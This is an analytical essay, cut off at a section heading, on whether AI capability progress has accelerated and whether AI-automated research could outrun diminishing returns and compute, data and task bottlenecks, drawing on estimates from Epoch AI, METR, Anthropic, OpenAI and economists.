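Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training. Epoch fitted a curve relating the scores of OpenAI's earlier models to their training compute, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On a test of difficult science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Epoch repeated the exercise on two mathematics tests and with Anthropic's models, treating Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning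 training. Its central estimate of the gain was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. At tenfold growth a year, that is about one year of progress, though it could be anywhere from none to two years.

Part of the gain came from letting the models work longer on each question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much when it used extended reasoning. Epoch's data suggest that the new training and the longer answers contributed about equally, so in a tenfold gain, each would account for a factor of about three. The estimate leaves out other improvements between the models and relies on guesses about which model was built on which.

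Reasoning appears to help with a wider range of tasks than a calculator does, but it helps unevenly. About 10% of the tests Epoch checked showed essentially no benefit. The models improved a great deal at competition mathematics but hardly at all at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch suspects this is partly because computers can easily check mathematical answers, which makes mathematics easier to train on.

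A large gain on a few tests might not change the overall rate of progress, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures over time. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests. The time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The other two are an index of mathematics tests and a measure based on WeirdML, a set of programming problems.

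Three of these measures correct for question difficulty, which matters because the same rise in ability can have very different effects on a score. In Epoch's formula for mathematics, a one-point rise in ability can increase a model's chance of answering correctly from 50% to 73% on a question at its own level, but only from about 2% to 5% on a question far above it. Without a correction, steady progress would look like a jump whenever models reached the level of a particular test.

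Epoch's researchers tested eight curves on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early data and checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the test. On the general index, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the best predictions came from using two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump, and their line then rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models.

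The result doesn't prove that there was a jump. On each of the three measures, several smoothly accelerating curves, with no break between the old models and the new ones, predicted the data about as well. The timing is also uncertain. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, found that the general index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1. Reasoning models also coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning and more compute per answer, so one upgrade may not account for the whole acceleration.

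WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, conditions unlike those developers have trained them for. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch could easily have missed a change.

Over a longer period, a faster trend can matter more than the jump that starts it. According to *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons used to double about every seven months, but in 2024 and 2025 they doubled about every three and a half months. In those two years, models made about four years' worth of progress at the old pace, spread over many releases. The article predicted that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute. A reader commented that the graph looks more like a single step followed by a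 return to the old slope if models have to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time.

### Claude Mythos and the unreleased models

The clearest candidate for a jump between two models in 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group of partners in April. In the accompanying report, Anthropic plotted its models' scores on its own version of Epoch's index. The scores had risen steadily for years, and Mythos Preview scored above that trend. Anthropic split the trend at three different models and calculated that progress after the split was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the model chosen. The error bars are wide because few of the tests are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well.

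Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from AI. If so, Mythos Preview is evidence of how large an upgrade human researchers can find, but offers little evidence about AI systems that improve themselves.

*Over eight months of progress in two* converts the jump into months of progress. Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. At the previous rate, that gain would have taken about six months. The article gets 8.6 months using the steepest of Anthropic's slopes. Mythos Preview therefore came roughly four to seven months earlier than the previous rate would have predicted.

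Even this modest lead depends on which tests are included. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch's public index. Anthropic's version of the index includes many internal tests, and the company may train its models more for the skills those tests measure. The outside estimates are rough. One used an AI model to convert Anthropic's scores to the public scale, and at least one converted score was wrong.

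The evidence of a jump is stronger for hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure whether a model can exploit a known weakness in software. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos Preview's lead was large enough to make a practical difference, since it could often turn a weakness into a way to run any code on the target machine, which earlier models could rarely do.

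It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding weaknesses. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to the companies searching for them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. In curl, a widely used program that several AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

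Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, returned to the earlier trend, and Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus 4.8, released in May, did not surpass Mythos Preview either. Someone who plotted only the released models could conclude that the jump was an isolated event and that the pace of progress had not lastingly changed.

This conclusion no longer holds once the unreleased models are included. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three more models between July and October without releasing them. It shared their scores with METR, which evaluates AI systems and now estimates that Anthropic's progress is about twice as fast as before October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz points out on his blog, thezvi, that with these models added, the graph shows a steeper trend instead of a single step at Mythos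 Preview.

Some outside testers had an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much better. To anyone who saw only the April version, the improvement looked more sudden than it was.

### Jumps in older technologies

Language models have only a few years of data, but AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps in technologies with longer histories. It examined 38 trends in 21 areas, including ships, bridges, explosives and chess programs, and measured each jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it was. For example, if a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it would have made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

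The researchers found 63 events that each moved a trend ahead by at least ten years' worth of progress. For many of these, the earlier data were so patchy that the previous trend was hard to determine. Ten events clearly made more than a century of progress at once. The researchers had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so jumps are more common in the survey than in technology generally. Even so, only about 1.4% of new data points in a trend were clear jumps of more than a century.

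Neither of the two AI examples had a jump worth more than ten years of progress. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that persuaded many researchers to adopt deep learning. However, AlexNet could be compared with only two years of earlier competition results.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, examines the ten largest jumps and suggests causes for several of them. One jump came with the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none could fly far enough to compete with ships on that route. The first one that could was about four times as fast as the best liner. This is a real case of the missing-component argument, where the missing component was range. The first intercontinental missile followed a similar pattern in 1957, and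 Grace thinks that someone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump.

Nuclear weapons depended on a newly discovered physical process as well as enormous spending. Conventional explosives had become about four times as powerful per kilogram over a thousand years, and the first atomic bombs were then a couple of thousand times more powerful per kilogram. A new class of superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, also surprised physicists, who had thought their theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). In 1987 a new material superconducted at more than 90 kelvin.

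Other jumps happened because someone paid for something that most people didn't want. The *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, lost money for years. The German army built the Paris Gun mainly to frighten Parisians, and it could fire a shell 25 miles into the air. These are poor models for an AI upgrade if Christiano is right that companies have already taken the profitable steps, but they show that a single determined buyer can push a technology well beyond its previous trend.

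As with Epoch's comparison of curves, the size of a jump in the survey depends on the earlier trend one assumes. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if ships in general had been growing faster and faster, as warships had. Some jumps also began a faster trend, as reasoning models may have. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before.

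### What the record can't rule out

On broad measures of ability, the largest jump from a single upgrade to a language model came from reasoning training and equaled about one year of ordinary progress. AI Impacts uses a threshold of ten years of progress. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, an upgrade would have to improve a model as much as a ten-billion-fold increase in training compute to reach that threshold, which is far more than any measured upgrade has achieved.

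The ten-year mark is a poor guide to danger, though, because AI improves much faster than bridges or ships. In 2024 and 2025, time horizons grew about tenfold a year. At that pace, a one-year jump would take a system from tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take more than a full working day, and a three-year jump would take it to tasks that take about six months of work.

A short record also can't exclude rare events. Suppose there have been twenty major upgrades to language models and each had a 5% chance of causing a ten-year jump. There would still be a 36% chance of seeing no such jump. All the upgrades measured here were also found mainly by people, so their sizes are weak evidence of how large the jump would be from an improvement that lets a system find the next one by itself.

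The AI Impacts method also leaves out cases in which a measure goes from zero to its first positive value, because there is no earlier trend to compare them with. Compute-equivalent gain has a similar limit, since it can only measure improvements that enough extra training compute would also have produced. If a new learning method gave the assistant an ability that no amount of compute could give today's models, such as learning a profession from months of work, the gain would have no finite value.

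## Whether automated research can outrun diminishing returns and bottlenecks

People found almost all the upgrades that researchers have measured so far. AI systems could put far more labour into finding new ones, but more labour may not be enough. Chan and colleagues name four frictions: ideas get harder to find, compute and data are scarce, some tasks resist automation, and some steps simply take time.

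Estimates of these frictions vary widely, partly because researchers ask different questions. Some ask how progress would change once AI did all the research. Others ask whether AI's present contribution is enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. Their answers conflict less than they seem to, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain acceleration today could become strong enough later.

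### How fast ideas get harder to find

In the standard equation, fully automated research accelerates if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), who compared the historical growth of algorithmic efficiency in three subfields of AI with the growth of each subfield's workforce. They counted everyone who had published a paper in a subfield as part of its workforce. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9.

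The uncertainty is large. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for the other two subfields both extend well below 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sets two of these estimates beside others, including one that Ege Erdil and colleagues based on computer chess:

| Estimate by | Based on | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
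| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

The value of r depends heavily on how one measures research effort. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year. If research effort grows 2.3-fold a year, as OpenAI's staff did, r is about 1.3. If effort grows only 1.5-fold, r is 2.7, and if it also triples, r is exactly 1. A count of published authors could overstate or understate the growth in effort, because it may leave out people in neighbouring fields whose numbers grew faster or slower.

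Chan and colleagues also point out that compute grew rapidly during the same years. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from extra chips, which would make estimates of r too high. But most estimates exclude improvements that developers make after the main training run, and this would make the estimates too low.

Chan and colleagues forecast that progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation, assuming that r stays at these levels and nothing else interferes. The forecast uses the averages for the three subfields, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is surprisingly high because economists usually expect λ to be below 1.

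The speed of the acceleration depends on λ as well as r. With the same r of about 1.4 but a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about two years. With a λ of 0.6, it takes about three years, and efficiency has to improve almost a millionfold, compared with about 360-fold in Chan and colleagues' version. Software might well reach its limits before then.

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that such models greatly overestimate what extra AI researchers would add. In the experiments he reviews, larger teams of agents solve many problems faster, but they are not much better at problems that defeat a smaller team. The gains look logarithmic at best, so going from 100 agents to 1,000 helps no more than going from 10 to 100. If AI research works the same way, adding more copies can't make up for ideas becoming steadily harder to find.

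OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once over 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Naam replies that someone still has to measure how much the additional agents contributed. That is reasonable, but a team working on one problem also doesn't represent a whole field well. A laboratory has thousands of separate questions and could give each agent a different one, so its returns from adding agents may fall more slowly than a single team's.

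### Compute for experiments

A larger workforce needs computers to test its ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) studied whether extra labour can make up for scarce compute. Earlier discussions had borrowed an estimate of how easily machines and workers can replace each other in manufacturing plants, which may have little to do with AI research. Whitfill and Wu instead used changes in the price of compute relative to researchers' wages. If compute gets cheaper and companies then spend a larger share of their budget on it, they are using compute in place of people, and people could presumably replace some compute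 too.

The companies' spending is hard to interpret because it is unclear whether to treat what they bought as computing or as useful experiments. A given amount of computing has become much cheaper. But if an experiment must be a certain fraction of the size of the largest training runs to be useful, the price of a useful experiment may have risen, because those runs have grown so quickly. A company that spends a larger share of its budget on something as its price rises probably can't do without it. The same spending record can therefore support opposite conclusions about whether researchers can replace compute. Tadepalli reports that estimates by Whitfill and Wu range from a case in which extra researchers are useless without extra compute to one in which either can replace the other.

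Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. Better algorithms would not remove the limit, because they reduce the computing needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. Suppose a laboratory trains its best model on all its chips for three months, and each useful experiment needs 1% of that computing. In the next three months the laboratory can run a hundred experiments, however good its software is and however many AI researchers it has.

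Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow like this. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale. But researchers already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, and a huge AI workforce might get much better at this.

Training compute could become a limit too. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have recently improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm doesn't help until the company has enough compute to use it, so progress on a fixed number of chips would eventually stop. But researchers may have favoured algorithms that work best with more compute because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other kinds.

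A company that profits from better AI can also buy more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that this economic loop can help offset diminishing returns. It is slower than the software loop and may become very expensive. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before.

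### Data

According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are.

AI can produce its own training data where a computer can check the results, as one model did by writing programming puzzles for itself. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that this also seems to work fairly well in mathematics. Much of AI research suits this approach too, but in biology an agent might wait weeks for a laboratory result that turns out to be ambiguous.

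Some of the progress counted as algorithmic in the estimates of r may also come from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Some of this progress, such as filtering poor text out of the original training data, looks like a one-time gain. Building new practice tasks for reinforcement learning could continue for longer, and AI systems could do much of the work.

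A more fundamental objection comes from *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, which argues that nobody can get good at solving problems without a source of problems, and that the only source for general ability is slow, expensive contact with the real world. If so, a company could not produce a superintelligence entirely inside a data centre. This is less reassuring for a deployed system, because the assistant with forty million users is already given a wide variety of real problems every day, and its developer could use them to train the next version if users allowed it.

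### Tasks and steps that stay slow

Some parts of AI research may resist automation for a long time. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* suggests that AI may take over all of a programmer's coding well before it can negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers. Such predictions are risky, because designing algorithms also seemed fairly safe from automation until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve started doing it.

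Uneven automation could cause a burst of progress that soon ends. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' models, training depends on two processes and AI can improve only one of them, so progress stalls once the other accounts for nearly all the cost. Other improvements have a low limit. For example, a program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Progress could accelerate sharply while AI made these improvements, and an observer might easily mistake that for the start of an explosion.

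Tasks that still require humans need not stop an intelligence explosion if AI takes them over quickly enough. This theoretical result, which Chan and colleagues cite, comes from work by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues on automated research in both software and hardware. Nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate or how much they will slow the rest of the research.

Researchers know even less about steps that take a fixed amount of time. Ord has shown that if each round of improvement takes some minimum time, growth can't be infinite but can still be very fast. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far developers could avoid long training runs by repeatedly improving one model.

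### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop as a whole so that they don't have to resolve every friction first. They treat it as a chain of elasticities, each of which is the percentage by which an output rises when one of its inputs rises by 1%. Suppose 1% more algorithmic efficiency gives 2% more capability, each 1% of capability adds 0.3% to research effort, and each 1% of research effort eventually adds 1% to efficiency. Multiplying these gives the strength of the loop, 2 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.6, so an initial 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of only 0.6%.

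If the product is above 1, AI progress keeps accelerating even without growth in human labour or compute. A bottleneck anywhere in the loop lowers the product. If experiments run short of compute, for example, a more capable model adds less to research effort.

To quantify this chain, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With training compute fixed, gaining one point takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency. They assume that 15% more research effort eventually yields 15% more efficiency, because both have been growing about threefold a year. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

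The actual gain has been about 9% per point, by one estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the engineers would have become more than nine times as productive.

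The difference between 9% and 15% is small compared with the uncertainty in both figures. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It is also a gain in engineers' work, and research needs compute as well as labour. One estimate puts labour at a third of the cost of developing a model. If its share of research costs is the same, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort by only about 3% per point, which would make the loop about five times too weak.

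Other plausible figures would make the gain large enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research inputs, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% gain per point. The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If all of the improvement had come with the last eight points, each would have added about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

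Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a post from September 2026, he calculates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away. The lower end of his range is close to what Cunningham and colleagues' method gives when labour is a third of research costs.

Naam's case relies on diminishing returns at every step. For example, OpenAI increased its token use per researcher 124-fold, but the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If that relationship continued, doubling the number of experiments would take more than a thousand times as many tokens. But the number of experiments is a weak measure of what AI contributes. Computing power limits how many a laboratory can run, and an AI system that chose better experiments would speed up research without increasing their number.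 Naam calls his calibration tentative and still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even a self-sustaining loop might not produce a superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only narrow capabilities, and broad ones may lag if they require data that better algorithms don't supply.

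Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration, mostly in tasks that computers can check, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It might not stay narrow, because a system working toward better test scores might discover a way to learn from very few examples and to keep learning after release. If the developer gave that method to the assistant with forty million users, an improvement that began in coding could quickly spread to the rest of the assistant's work.

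### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli doubts the standard equation's assumption that enough mediocre researchers can always replace a great one, which Chan and colleagues also mention as a weakness. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much AI gets done on those tasks, and how well, with a given amount of compute. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks ever faster but has to wait for people to finish theirs. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

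Efficiency and capability each have their own r, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli's baseline is growth of about 2.5-fold a year, only slightly faster than the growth in research staff, so r is 1.07, as in the table above. For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. Tadepalli then uses the lengths of 96 of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. This gives an r of 3.45 for capability.

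Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different combinations of plausible inputs. Both values were above 1 in 49% of them, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it only reflects how widely the published estimates vary.

Efficiency may be the weaker side only because the capability estimate is generous. If the time horizon doubles about every 4.3 months and each doubling automates 60% of the remaining work, then after three doublings, or about thirteen months, people would do only 6% of the work they do now. But METR's tests consist of separate tasks with scorable results. If real research contains much more long and ill-defined work, capability could be the weaker side.

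The rate of efficiency progress also affects the outcome most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Measurements of this rate vary widely. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware. Tadepalli's main source, which removes the effect of hardware, gives only about 3.2-fold a year. If the true rate were fivefold, r for efficiency would be about 1.9 instead of 1.07.

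Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs the AI researchers. It leaves out compute for training and experiments, and a shortage of either could prevent an explosion even under conditions where the simulations produced one.

### Why the answers differ

| Estimate by | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | AI does all the research and has enough compute and data | Progress becomes ten times as fast within about 1.5 years |
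| Tadepalli | AI keeps improving at recent rates and has enough compute for experiments | Both conditions for an explosion hold in 49% of simulations |
| Cunningham and colleagues | AI adds as much per point of capability as it has since early 2025 | The loop has a little over half the strength it needs |
| Naam | Present data on the loop, with steep diminishing returns | The loop is five to ten times too weak |

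Chan and colleagues accept Cunningham and colleagues' result and write that AI's productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. Their own forecast starts later, when people no longer delay any part of the work.

Naam disagrees with them more fundamentally, because he expects steep diminishing returns to continue after full automation. If a laboratory multiplied its AI researchers by ten and kept the same chips for experiments, Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 implies that software would improve about 25 times as fast, provided compute did not hold it back, while Naam would expect a small gain.

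### How large an explosion could be

The size of an explosion depends on how long r stays above 1 and how far software can still improve. Davidson and Houlden's range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, includes values on both sides of 1. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that Davidson's estimates include the possibility of a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year. If that refers to effective compute, which has recently grown about tenfold a year, it would equal three years of progress in one. The article also cites research based on interviews with AI researchers, which estimated that progress could become 2 to 20 times as fast.

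With Davidson and Houlden's central r of 1.2, the feedback loop would accelerate slowly. If λ is 0.6, efficiency has to improve ten-billion-fold before it grows ten times as fast as at the start. A large explosion would then have to come mostly from the initial surge in research labour when AI took over, and a shortage of compute for experiments could greatly reduce that surge. With an r of 3.6 and the same λ, an improvement of about 200-fold would produce the same tenfold speed-up, so the loop could become very fast long before software reached its limits.

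## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion mostly start from the point when AI does all the research. In 2026, people still direct the research at the leading companies, with help from AI systems. Until recently, almost all public information about how much AI helps came from the companies themselves. The most thorough outside estimate so far is that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, mostly because of AI.

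### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, had staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, internal survey results, and figures on training compute, staff numbers, the amount of code teams wrote and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about fifteen employees. METR takes no payment for such work, but it had free use of Anthropic's models.

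METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

After weighing the other evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

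The result was unexpected because research tends to get harder and progress depends partly on compute, so doubling the pace should require an enormous increase in some other input. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would have added 0.8, and without it Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace.

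METR thinks causes other than AI's help with research played a large part in the acceleration when it began in late 2025. Progress can speed up without AI doing any research. Epoch AI found that this happened when human researchers introduced reasoning models.

Employees told METR that AI speeds up the work mainly by assisting researchers, not by making contributions entirely on its own, although METR saw signs that this would soon change. METR also found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. It has little confidence in that finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

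### Reasons to doubt the figure

Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. According to METR, much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should.

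Anthropic's public statements had been more reassuring than its private ones. In August, it said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

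METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The index may also overstate the speed-up, because it mainly covers tasks whose results are easy to check. If models improve more slowly at open-ended work, such as deciding which research project to start, their overall progress has sped up less than the index suggests.

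Anthropic's earlier pace may also have been unusually slow. Suppose it would normally have gained 14 points a year but gained only 10 in the baseline period, and now gains 20. Its measured pace has doubled, but is only about 1.4 times its normal pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Other choices in the analysis give results from 1.1 to 2.9.

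The estimate could also be too low. Some of the growth rates METR examined have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical effects.

### What OpenAI's agents can do alone

Two weeks after METR published its assessment, OpenAI released narrower figures on how often its coding agents finish a research task without human help, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

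The rates vary widely by type of work. Some figures in the table come directly from OpenAI's release, and the others come from coverage of it by several outlets, including TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Type of task | Finished without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
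| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for running models | 25% |

Suppose a researcher spends 10 hours a week monitoring training runs and 30 hours building environments. If agents took over 79% of the monitoring and 29% of the building, she would still have about 23 hours of work, so she could go only about 1.7 times as fast. She would also have to check the agents' output, since work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes.

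Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and OpenAI warns that changes in those choices may account for part of the improvement since March. The figures could overstate the improvement if researchers have learned which jobs suit an agent, or understate it if they have started giving agents harder work within the same range of hours.

OpenAI's agents have contributed few of the main ideas behind its models so far. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, researchers working on the main training run had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One of them said that the main idea was his own but only worked well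 after Codex suggested a change. Another had no confidence that people would stay better than the agents at producing ideas for long.

On OpenAI's version of the capability index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about a sixth more than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, so progress doesn't appear to have doubled. But the two figures come from different versions of the index and cover overlapping periods. Most of OpenAI's period also came before its researchers' use of agents rose from 0.5 agent working days per researcher per day in May to 5.7 in October.

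### From more code to better models

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. By October, employees using its best internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. The measured pace of progress had only doubled. These figures can differ so much because each measures a different stage of the work.

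If a researcher spends half her time coding, making coding instant would at most double her output. The amount of code she writes would also at most double, as long as every project still needed the same ratio of code to other work. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that researchers now use more code for each unit of other work. For example, they may test ideas in code that they would once have rejected after a discussion.

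Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much more research the extra code represents. Kwa (2026) finds that if a line of code is still worth as much as it was before 2025, coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output under every standard economic model he tried. For example, if output is the square root of code multiplied by other work, eight times as much code with the same amount of other work gives about 2.8 times the output.

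Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him. The weakest assumption is that a line of code has constant value, since an agent can write a long program almost as easily as a short one. One commenter on Kwa's note said that their team could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

Research also depends on inputs other than labour, mainly compute, which don't become more productive just because people write code faster. If labour makes up a third of research costs, as in the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, a twelvefold gain in labour productivity raises total research effort only about 2.3-fold. This would fit METR's estimate fairly well, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because the twelvefold figure comes from informal polls on the company's chat system, which METR considers very weak evidence.

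OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) draws the same distinction, and the company expects overall progress to lag behind measures of activity such as the amount of code written and the number of experiments run.

### Why self-reports are unreliable

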